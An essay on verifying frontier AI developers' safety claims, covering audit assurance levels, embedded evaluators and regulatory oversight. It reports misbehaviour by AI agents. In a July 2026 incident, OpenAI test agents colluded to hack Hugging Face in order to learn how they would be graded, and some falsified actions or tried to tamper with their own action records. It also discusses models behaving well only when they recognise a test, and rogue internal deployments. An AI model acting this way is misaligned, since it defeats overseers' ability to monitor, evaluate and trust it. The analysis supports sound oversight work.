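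A company could also publish every report on time and fill it with platitudes. Karnofsky concedes that the policy's wording doesn't force the reports to be good. He hopes that outsiders will compare different companies' reports and pressure the companies that write bad ones. Even a candid report need not affect what the company does. One commenter noticed that the policy requires Anthropic to say whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, but doesn't require the chief executive to act on the answer.

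An outsider therefore has some reason to expect Anthropic to reveal how dangerous it thinks its models are, and much less reason to expect it to stop because of what it finds. Anthropic has already disclosed small lapses that outsiders might never have discovered, which supports the first expectation. As for stopping, Mowshowitz puts more hope in a company taking a stand now than in its saying it will take one later. He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause. Until then, anyone who opposed regulation in 2023 because Anthropic had promised to pause should find another reason or change their mind.

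## What outsiders can verify about an AI developer

A report by someone who has examined a developer from the inside would be a better reason for trust than a promise to pause. Miles Brundage, who led the 2020 study of verifiable claims, has since worked with a larger group on how to produce such reports. Their paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), argues that developers cannot earn justified trust just by publishing more, because some details have to stay confidential and only experts can interpret many of the others. The group wants independent auditors to study the confidential material and publish conclusions others can rely on, as auditors of company accounts do. They also point out that frontier AI currently gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or the food supply.

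### Four levels of assurance

Anyone who relies on an audit needs to know how much the auditors saw. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can give. "Assurance" here means the auditors' confidence in their findings, not the general assurances that developers give.

| Level | How long it takes | What auditors see | What they take on trust |
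|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, which they can question with its safety filters on or off; an organisation chart and a few internal documents | How the company trained the model, whether staff do what the documents say, and whether there are other systems it hasn't mentioned |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of training and testing logs; records of decisions and past incidents; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them |
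| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models and training data, internal messages about safety, and any decision they want to examine | That the monitoring works, that nobody has compromised the hardware, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, tests of the hardware and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has invented a way of cheating unknown to the people who designed the checks |

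A company's procedure for releasing models shows how the levels differ. At AAL-1, the auditors read the procedure and judge whether it is sensible. At AAL-2, they check the records of a particular release and interview the people involved to find out whether the company followed the procedure. At AAL-3, they watch the next release decision as the company makes it. At AAL-4, they can also check that the company isn't secretly running another model that never went through the procedure.

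In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best of current practice and recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI. They proposed AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and thought it could be ready by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their secrets and standardising methods. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, but might become so in 2027 with significant investment. The paper calls both dates uncertain.

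The paper roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. A company that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing can afford any of these. The more serious obstacles are trade secrets and, at the higher levels, the need for technology that doesn't exist yet.

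### Four claims a developer might make

Outsiders can already check fairly well whether a model passed the safety tests its developer says it passed. AAL-1 auditors can run their own tests, and AAL-2 auditors can also rerun some of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. Auditors are more likely to find misreported results if they rerun more tests. If a company misreports five of 100 test results, auditors who rerun ten tests at random have a 42 percent chance of picking at least one of the five, and auditors who rerun thirty have an 84 percent chance.

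Passing a test is weak evidence if the test is too easy. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, gives an example from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. But the model had reached the top score on most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. An outsider could confirm what the staff answered, but would have to work with the model for some time to judge whether they were right.

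A claim that the model's weights are secure is harder to check. An AAL-1 audit hardly addresses it, because the audit concentrates on how a model behaves. AAL-2 auditors can find basic failures, such as too many employees being able to copy the weights. They could also hire people to try to break in, although a failed attempt shows only that those people could not do it in the time they had. The absence of any known theft doesn't prove much either, since a thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may guard its public service well but its training systems badly, and they say that at least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen. Auditors can currently verify that particular protections exist, but not that the weights are safe from the most capable thieves.

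Third, the company might claim to have safeguards around the models only its own staff use. Developers run many models at once, including unfinished versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Auditors could accurately report that the public model was well controlled but miss a more dangerous internal one.

Outsiders have begun to examine these internal models, with the companies' permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR more direct access to confidential information than in its earlier evaluations. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents operate without the company's permission. It found that the agents lacked the means to make such deployments very robust,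 but expected this to change substantially within months. Outsiders can therefore now partly check the claim that internal models are safeguarded, and on METR's evidence the claim was only partly true.

The hardest claim to check is that executives weighed the risks before a release. AAL-2 auditors can establish that the executives received a risk assessment before they decided, and that the company followed its own procedure. They can also ask staff whether anyone objected. But an executive who has already decided can still attend a briefing and sign the form. Knowing whether a briefing had ever changed the plan, and what the executives wrote to each other afterwards, would be more informative. AAL-3 auditors would have those messages, and executives would find it difficult to keep up a pretence with them for several years.

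### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation shows what outsiders can learn when a developer gives them access after an incident. In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in detail.

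The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. At first they worked with about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and written reasoning), which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI gave them a much broader set, and they eventually had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the data.

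They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how an automated program would score their test. OpenAI could have announced all this itself, but people would have had less reason to believe it.

The investigators could not question the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to ask for data and rely on what they received. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, the agents had falsified actions. The investigators found only small, obvious falsifications but could not rule out subtler ones.

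The material was also far too much for three people to read, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. METR caught the model making several errors and could not rule out that it had lied about what it read.

Some of the most important questions were outside the agreed scope. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, whether its planned remedies would work or whether the incident was part of a pattern. The last question has since reached the courts. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR had already acknowledged that a full investigation, including root causes, could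 take weeks or months, The Decoder reported.

OpenAI could remove any confidential information from the published account, although it had agreed that METR could describe the scope and terms. METR said that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI had taken out nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also admitted that it had considered the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in when it drafted the report. The report is good evidence of what the agents did, but much weaker evidence of how responsibly OpenAI had behaved, which is what people deciding whether to trust the company would most like to know.

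### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies without waiting for something to go wrong. Sam Altman said the evaluators would have "employee-like access", and Dario Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

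Later that September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but it had not settled what evaluators could see or how they would report their findings. On 15 October, it announced a fuller arrangement with METR. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these publicly without revealing what was removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with METR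 as they would with colleagues.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and Accenture, which already had a joint business with Anthropic. SecureBio is reviewing only the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

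OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors with different tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

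The fourth assessor, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that the team will investigate whether models try to subvert OpenAI's control over them or their successors. OpenAI and Apollo have divided this question into four claims, including that training did not encourage subversion and that models have not attempted it during internal use. This follows Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims.

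But the assessors at OpenAI have much less freedom than an employee. If someone OpenAI hasn't already approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

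Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may publicly disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protection is useful because it lets readers know where evidence is missing. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but says the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

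Mowshowitz is right about the pledge, at least so far. "Employee-like access" is vague, since an engineer and a receptionist see different things, but few employees need permission to talk to most of their colleagues. Anthropic has come much closer to doing what it said. METR's access at Anthropic still falls short of AAL-3, because AAL-3 auditors could examine any system they chose, including the design of the models.

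Anthropic compared its arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks. Unlike those banks, though, Anthropic and OpenAI host their inspectors voluntarily and can remove them. Outsiders can now check whether METR and Apollo publish their reports, which redactions they object to, and whether the companies invite them back after an unfavourable finding.

### Why a verified act is not a verified outcome

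Even if auditors confirm that a developer ran every test it promised and that the model passed them all, the model might still hurt someone.

One reason is that audits go out of date. Brundage and colleagues say an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A company might give the model a new tool or relax one of its filters without changing the model. Two safe components can also be dangerous in combination. A model that refuses to help with a crime in a single conversation may carry out that crime through a series of innocent-looking steps once a company builds it into an agent. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings expire automatically when those conditions change.

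Even a document can change while outsiders are reviewing it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses a version that Anthropic shared on 3 March, twenty days after the version METR first reviewed. In a summary of its review of the earlier version, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the newer version, and promised another review if any changes affected its opinions. A reader told only that METR had reviewed the report would not know which version it reviewed.

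Tests also cover only the dangers that somebody thought of. OpenAI's agents were being tested on their ability to exploit software flaws, and the incident came from what hundreds of them did after finding each other. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Auditors could have correctly certified that OpenAI ran all its usual tests before each release without making Hugging Face any safer.

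The third problem, which is specific to AI, is that a model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Apollo has shown in joint research with OpenAI that this awareness affects what models do. The Hugging Face transcripts provide similar evidence. In at least a fifth of them, agents showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and when they gave a reason, it was to fool the program they expected to grade them.

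An invented example shows how much this can distort a test. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10 percent of real situations, but recognises 95 percent of tests as tests and behaves well in those. It then misbehaves in only 0.5 percent of tests. The chance that it gets through 200 tests without a single failure is

0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

A model that misbehaves one time in ten would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of passing all 200 tests if it could not recognise tests at all. If it could recognise them and behave well during them, auditors could run all 200 and truthfully report no failures.

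AAL-2 auditors can reduce this problem by checking a model's internals for signs of concealment, and embedded evaluators can study records of ordinary use, where there are fewer signs of a test. Neither method is reliable enough yet to eliminate the problem. Part of Apollo's job at OpenAI is to find out whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion.

### How much is left to trust

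After an AAL-1 audit, people still have to trust a developer about nearly everything except how one model behaved in the auditors' tests. AAL-2 auditors replace much of that trust with direct evidence about the areas they sample. But they still assume the company is not deceiving them, so a clean result is much better evidence that the company is careful than that it is honest.

Suppose a developer is equally likely to be careful, sloppy or deceptive, which is pessimistic but keeps the arithmetic simple. Suppose also that a careful developer has a 95 percent chance of passing an AAL-2 audit, a sloppy one 40 percent, and a deceptive one 90 percent because it knows what to hide. A pass then raises the probability that the developer is careful from 33 to 42 percent and that it is deceptive from 33 to 40 percent, and lowers the probability that it is sloppy from 33 to 18 percent. A pass should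 therefore reassure someone who mainly fears carelessness, but not someone who suspects the company of lying.

At AAL-3, a developer would find it hard to deceive auditors about anything major. People would mostly have to trust the monitoring equipment and the auditors instead of the company. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical person still would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high. An AAL-4 audit is meant for that person, who would have to take almost nothing about the company's past conduct on trust.

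Even thorough audits would have two limits. Auditors could confirm that a developer had correctly used the industry's best methods for controlling AI, but the model would still be dangerous if those methods had a flaw that nobody had discovered. Audits also cannot establish what executives will do next year about a problem that no rule covers, although auditors who had watched them handle several such problems would have better grounds for predicting it than anyone outside the companies has today.

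## Whether regulators and auditors can themselves be trusted

Someone who relies on an audit takes the auditor's word instead of the developer's. Like developers, auditors and regulators mostly offer the public a general assurance. The law that sets up a regulator typically requires it to protect people but lets it decide which companies to inspect and how hard to press them. So anyone who won't trust a developer based on a general assurance needs a reason to trust a regulator based on one.

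### Who guards the guardians?

The Roman poet Juvenal thought it pointless to put wives under guard because nobody could trust the guards. In his Nobel Prize lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) applied this problem to enforcement in general. If the guards need guards, the second set needs a third, and so on forever. The supply of guards is finite, and giving each guard several people to watch only helps until the guards run out of time.

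Some economists argue that a well-designed system enforces itself, since nobody in it can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Hurwicz objects that they consider only actions the rules allow. An honest report may be an auditor's best legal option, but the auditor may still do better by breaking the rules and hiding a client's problem. Enforcement works only if everyone, including regulators and auditors, finds breaking the rules less attractive than obeying them.

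Even so, Hurwicz observed that societies enforce many rules fairly well. Some barriers need no guard, such as devices that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Some judges and officials are honest, and can restrain those below them if they have enough authority. He also thought elections could help where nobody is honest. Voters endangered by lax inspectors don't need anyone to guard them, because they have their own reason to dismiss the minister in charge.

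Reputation can also help keep regulators and auditors honest. Lie-Panis (2026) argues in *Guarding the guardians* that, under the right conditions, one layer of accountability supports the next. To extend one of his examples, villagers can't monitor every boat's catch, but they may notice if the one warden who counts the fish starts taking bribes.

Oversight institutions can watch one another, whereas the regress argument assumes a line in which each watches only the one below. A court can overturn a regulator's decision, a parliament can cut its budget, and a foreign regulator can embarrass it by reaching a different conclusion. None of them has to be completely trustworthy, as long as each has something to gain by exposing the others' failures and somebody can remove those who fail.

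Their interests do have to differ. Suppose three bodies could each expose a dangerous company, and each keeps quiet 20 percent of the time. If they act independently, all three keep quiet only 0.8 percent of the time. Now suppose that in 10 percent of cases something they share, such as a need for the company's money, silences all of them at once. The chance that nobody speaks is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2³ ≈ 10.7%.

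Adding a fourth body of the same kind lowers this only to about 10.1 percent, and finding one that doesn't need the money would be far more useful.

This reply makes the regress manageable but doesn't remove the need for trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks Juvenal's question has no complete answer. In her BBC Reith Lectures, excerpted as *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) argues that every measure against betrayal ultimately depends on trusting someone, and that people need trust because all guarantees are incomplete.

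### Trusting the trustworthy

In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 talk, O'Neill says that trust is valuable to those who place it only if they place it well. She doesn't conclude that people should trust more. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, while parents who refused the MMR vaccine trusted too little. An audit that made people trust an untrustworthy company would be worse than no audit.

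She therefore sets two tests for any system of accountability. It should give the people under scrutiny a reason to behave well and help outsiders tell who does. A system can pass one test and fail the other. Doctors who hand patients a long consent form may be trustworthy, but a patient who can't understand the form learns nothing from it about whether to trust them. A 400-page safety report on an AI model could fail in the same way.

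O'Neill thinks that much of the accountability imposed on British schools, hospitals and universities failed both tests. Officials chose targets that were easy to measure, and professionals met them in ways that made their work worse. Schools had reason to pick easier exams, and hospitals had reason to treat whichever patients would shorten the waiting list fastest. She proposes "intelligent accountability", in which institutions keep some freedom to govern themselves within a framework of financial and other reporting. Instead of reporting a standard set of indicators, they explain their successes and failures to independent people with enough time and experience to judge the evidence.

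Part of her case is weak. She notes that trust fell in the polls during the decades when accountability grew, and suggests that the remedy was flawed. But she also insists that polls measure attitudes and are little evidence of who is trustworthy. If so, falling poll numbers can't show that the new controls made hospitals worse, or even failed to improve them.

Her alternative also needs judges who are both knowledgeable and independent, which again raises the question of who checks them. Few people understand frontier AI well enough to judge a developer's decisions, and many of those who do have worked for a developer or might want to. Still, a few informed people who can ask follow-up questions seem more likely to notice a bad decision than people who only review a long checklist.

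### What audits measure

In his 1997 book *The Audit Society*, the accounting professor Michael Power gave a more general account of why audits disappoint. Auditors can't watch everything an organisation does, so they examine its internal controls. The organisation responds by producing the records that auditors know how to check. Over time, work that leaves a tidy record displaces other work, and the auditors truthfully report that the records are in order. Power called such audits "rituals of verification" because they can reassure everyone while revealing little about the work itself.

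The same drift could lead an AI safety team to favor scored tests over an open-ended search for dangers, because a search that finds nothing leaves the team with little to show an auditor.

Power (2021) argues in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* that keeping an audit trail shapes people's habits, but that auditing is not inherently harmful to an organisation's values and may strengthen them. If managers know that auditors will ask who objected to a release, they may start asking their staff for objections. Whether the habit is a good one depends on what the auditors ask for. Auditors can also choose their own samples and repeat some of the work, so that a tidy record isn't enough to pass.

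### Experts who have to explain themselves

O'Neill worried that experts who work in public will hide their real reasons and invent better-sounding ones. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, thinks the damage goes further, because experts may also change what they do. Experts often have reasons outsiders can't follow, so if they must justify every decision to the public, they will be tempted to make only the decisions the public can understand.

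Nguyen's example is Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors. For years its key measure was how little a charity spent on overheads such as staff and administration. Charities competing for a good rating cut this spending so much that some could no longer work effectively. The measure looks sensible to a donor in a hurry, and it caused this harm without anyone having to lie. Nguyen distinguishes such public transparency from openness towards other experts, who can follow the real reasons, and considers the public kind the most intrusive.

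Suppose an experienced engineer thinks a new model is behaving strangely but can't say exactly why. If the company has to justify every delay with a published score, she may keep the concern to herself.

Nguyen accepts that transparency is sometimes necessary, because the privacy that lets experts use their judgment also hides bias and corruption. He thinks surveillance is easiest to justify when the stakes are high, the people being watched are likely to be corrupt or biased, and the watchers are careful and well-intentioned. The stakes are high in frontier AI, and developers have billions of dollars in incentives to be biased. His argument therefore supports showing the confidential details to expert auditors rather than keeping them from everyone. It also suggests requiring more justification from an engineer who wants to release a model than from one who wants to wait, since acting on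 a worry that someone can't explain usually does less harm than acting on their unexplained confidence.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and had audited the energy company Enron since the 1980s. In 2000, Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. If Andersen offended Enron, it could therefore lose the consulting fees as well as the audit fees.

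Enron used a network of partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts, and its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran some of them. In February 2001, senior partners at Arthur Andersen, its auditor, met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew about Fastow's conflict of interest, noted that fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year, and decided to stay. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's experts on accounting standards, had objected to some of Enron's methods. After Enron complained about him, Andersen took him off Enron's business.

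In October 2001, Enron announced a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, opened an inquiry. Staff at Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, shredded large numbers of Enron documents. Enron went bankrupt in December. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice the following year. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but the firm had already collapsed.

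Andersen was one of several firms whose checks could have exposed Enron's problems, but few of them had much to gain by being the first to object. The big accounting firms reviewed one another, and Deloitte approved Andersen's quality controls at around the time Enron was failing. The main credit-rating agencies, which are paid by the companies they rate, rated Enron's debt investment grade until four days before the bankruptcy.

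Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and required a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them. The SEC appoints the board's members and can remove them. The board is funded mainly by a compulsory levy on listed companies, which can't withhold it after a harsh inspection.

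The new regulator also needed oversight. Between 2015 and 2017, people at the PCAOB leaked to KPMG, another large firm, which of its audits the board was about to inspect. KPMG discovered the leak internally and reported it, and in 2019 it paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over the leak and over cheating on staff exams. In practice, no further overseer was needed, because the SEC had the power to punish the firm and no reason to protect it.

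Some evidence suggests that inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) improve audits. Some countries refused to let the board inspect their auditors, even those whose clients sold shares in the United States. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared these auditors with foreign auditors the board could inspect. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. The countries weren't chosen at random, so other differences between them may partly explain this result.

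### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to do part of the checking on its behalf while the manufacturers continue to pay them.

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, which changed how the plane handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In 2016, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. A single faulty sensor could set MCAS off. Key FAA officials did not know about the change, and they agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

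Congressional investigators found that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this and didn't tell the agency. In Boeing's own 2016 survey, 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded perceived undue pressure.

In October 2018, a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people. The FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, a second one crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day, the European Union a day later, and the FAA a day after that.

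The foreign regulators had less reason to protect Boeing's reputation or the FAA's earlier decision, as the reply to the regress argument would predict. But they had also accepted the FAA's original certification, and they acted only after 346 people had died.

Congress tightened the delegation system in 2020. The FAA now has to approve the manufacturers' employees who act for it, and manufacturers must disclose more about critical systems. Congress kept delegation because the FAA still can't do all the work itself. In September 2025, the FAA returned some of the authority it had taken from Boeing, letting the company issue final safety approvals for new aircraft in alternate weeks.

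The FAA relied on Boeing employees for expertise, and because those employees depended on Boeing for their jobs, the company could influence its regulator without bribing officials. An AI regulator is at least as likely to end up in this position, since developers hire many of the leading experts and can pay them far more than a government can.

### Who should pay AI auditors?

Developers currently choose who audits them and often pay for it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry, in either direction. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors.

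The best evidence on how auditors are paid comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly put some factories under a new system. The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

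The experiment changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the payments. Its approach would also be harder to apply to AI, because smoke can be measured correctly, but two honest auditors could disagree about whether executives took a warning seriously. There are also too few qualified auditors for random assignment to make much difference. But developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could choose the auditor and have a second team repeat part of the work.

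Insurers could pay auditors instead. An insurer that must compensate victims has reason to find out how dangerous a model is, but little reason to investigate disasters that its policy excludes. Brundage and colleagues mention that insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks. A government could pay auditors from taxes, but it may want its own country's developers to beat foreign competitors. Donors have no product to sell, but an auditor that depends on a few of them may be reluctant to disappoint them.

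Every way of funding audits has drawbacks, so somebody also has to oversee the auditors. At the moment, a poor AI auditor mostly risks its reputation, and developers who want a poor audit may be its best customers. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body, modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, with the government having the final say over the body's standards. They also want philanthropists, investors and insurers, as well as AI companies, to fund public assessments of audit quality.

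### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on the developers of these models, such as documenting them, and the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can test the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

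These powers make the Office very different from an auditor that a company invites and can dismiss. But a developer with €50 billion in annual turnover could be fined at most €1.5 billion, which might be less than it would earn by launching a few months before its rivals. The power to order a withdrawal is the stronger deterrent, if the Commission is willing to use it on a product that millions of Europeans rely on. The Office also has much less power over models that companies use only internally, because most of a developer's duties begin when it puts a model on the European market.

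The Office isn't independent of the Commission, which also wants to promote European AI and has to negotiate over trade with the United States, where most frontier developers are based. Developers can challenge the Office's decisions in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission, but is unlikely to do so over one badly supervised model. The Office is therefore overseen by bodies whose interests differ from its own, but companies have a clearer way to challenge overly strict decisions than the public has to challenge lenient ones.

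### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand access to a model. It tests what companies agree to show it, often before release, and has never claimed to be a regulator or to certify that a model is safe. It can still produce unwelcome findings. In 2024, it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported that publicly known tricks got past the model's safeguards in most cases.

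Companies could choose whether to allow the institute's tests, and they could refuse next time. Taxpayers fund the institute, but it needs the companies' models, so its staff have to worry about losing access, much as Andersen's partners had to worry about losing a client. The institute also belongs to the government department responsible for attracting AI investment to Britain. None of this is evidence that it has softened a report, but it does mean that a favourable report carries less weight than one from an equally expert body that could have insisted on seeing everything.

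A law giving the institute a right of access would remove the companies' leverage. The institute might lose some informal cooperation, but people in experiments reacted only mildly to being controlled. If a developer did stop cooperating because it no longer had a choice, the public would learn something useful about it.

### What surveys can reveal

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It found that 59 percent had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 percent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. Among more than 1,000 AI experts, the figures were 55 and 53 percent.

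Public trust in governments to regulate AI varies widely between countries. In Pew's 25-country report *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), 89 percent of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44 percent of Americans. In the median country, 53 percent trusted the EU to do so, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China.

These surveys measure how much people trust regulators, not whether that trust is warranted. Indian regulators might be twice as good as American ones, or Indians might just view their government more favourably. O'Neill adds that people readily express mistrust when they don't have to act on it. A government could raise its numbers with an advertising campaign. To find out whether its regulator deserved them, somebody would have to recheck the results, as the second team in Gujarat did when it measured the smoke again.

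## Designing oversight when not every action can be specified

In Gujarat, the second team could recheck the smoke because the state had already decided what to measure and how much was allowed. Some of an AI developer's decisions can be checked the same way. For many others, nobody can say in advance what the developer should do, or outsiders can't find out what it did.

These two difficulties need different remedies. The table sorts four decisions that one developer might face in the same year.

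| Decision | Can anyone specify the right act in advance? | Can outsiders check it? | What suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing test results | Yes | Yes | A rule, with audits |
| Securing the model's weights | Mostly | Not without help from inside | Records, and protection for staff who report failures |
| Judging whether a new kind of risk is acceptable | No | Yes, if the developer has to explain itself | A duty to give reasons, with later review |
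| Using models in its own research | No | Hardly | Prior approval, small reversible steps, or withholding the power |

### Publishing test results

A rule works well here because "publish before release" means much the same thing for every model, and anyone can compare the publication and release dates. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) made this a legal duty from January 2026. Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of how it assessed the model's catastrophic risks, what it found and how far outside evaluators took part.

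SB 53 also makes it harder to argue, as Google did over Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a release was only experimental. Under the law, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could still claim that a public launch was an evaluation, but it would have trouble explaining why it had made the model available to anyone who wanted it.

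A developer can remove trade secrets and dangerous details from what it publishes, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator can compare it with the published version during that time.

However, SB 53 doesn't specify how hard the tests have to be, and it doesn't require an audit. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a 2025 draft of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030 to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols.

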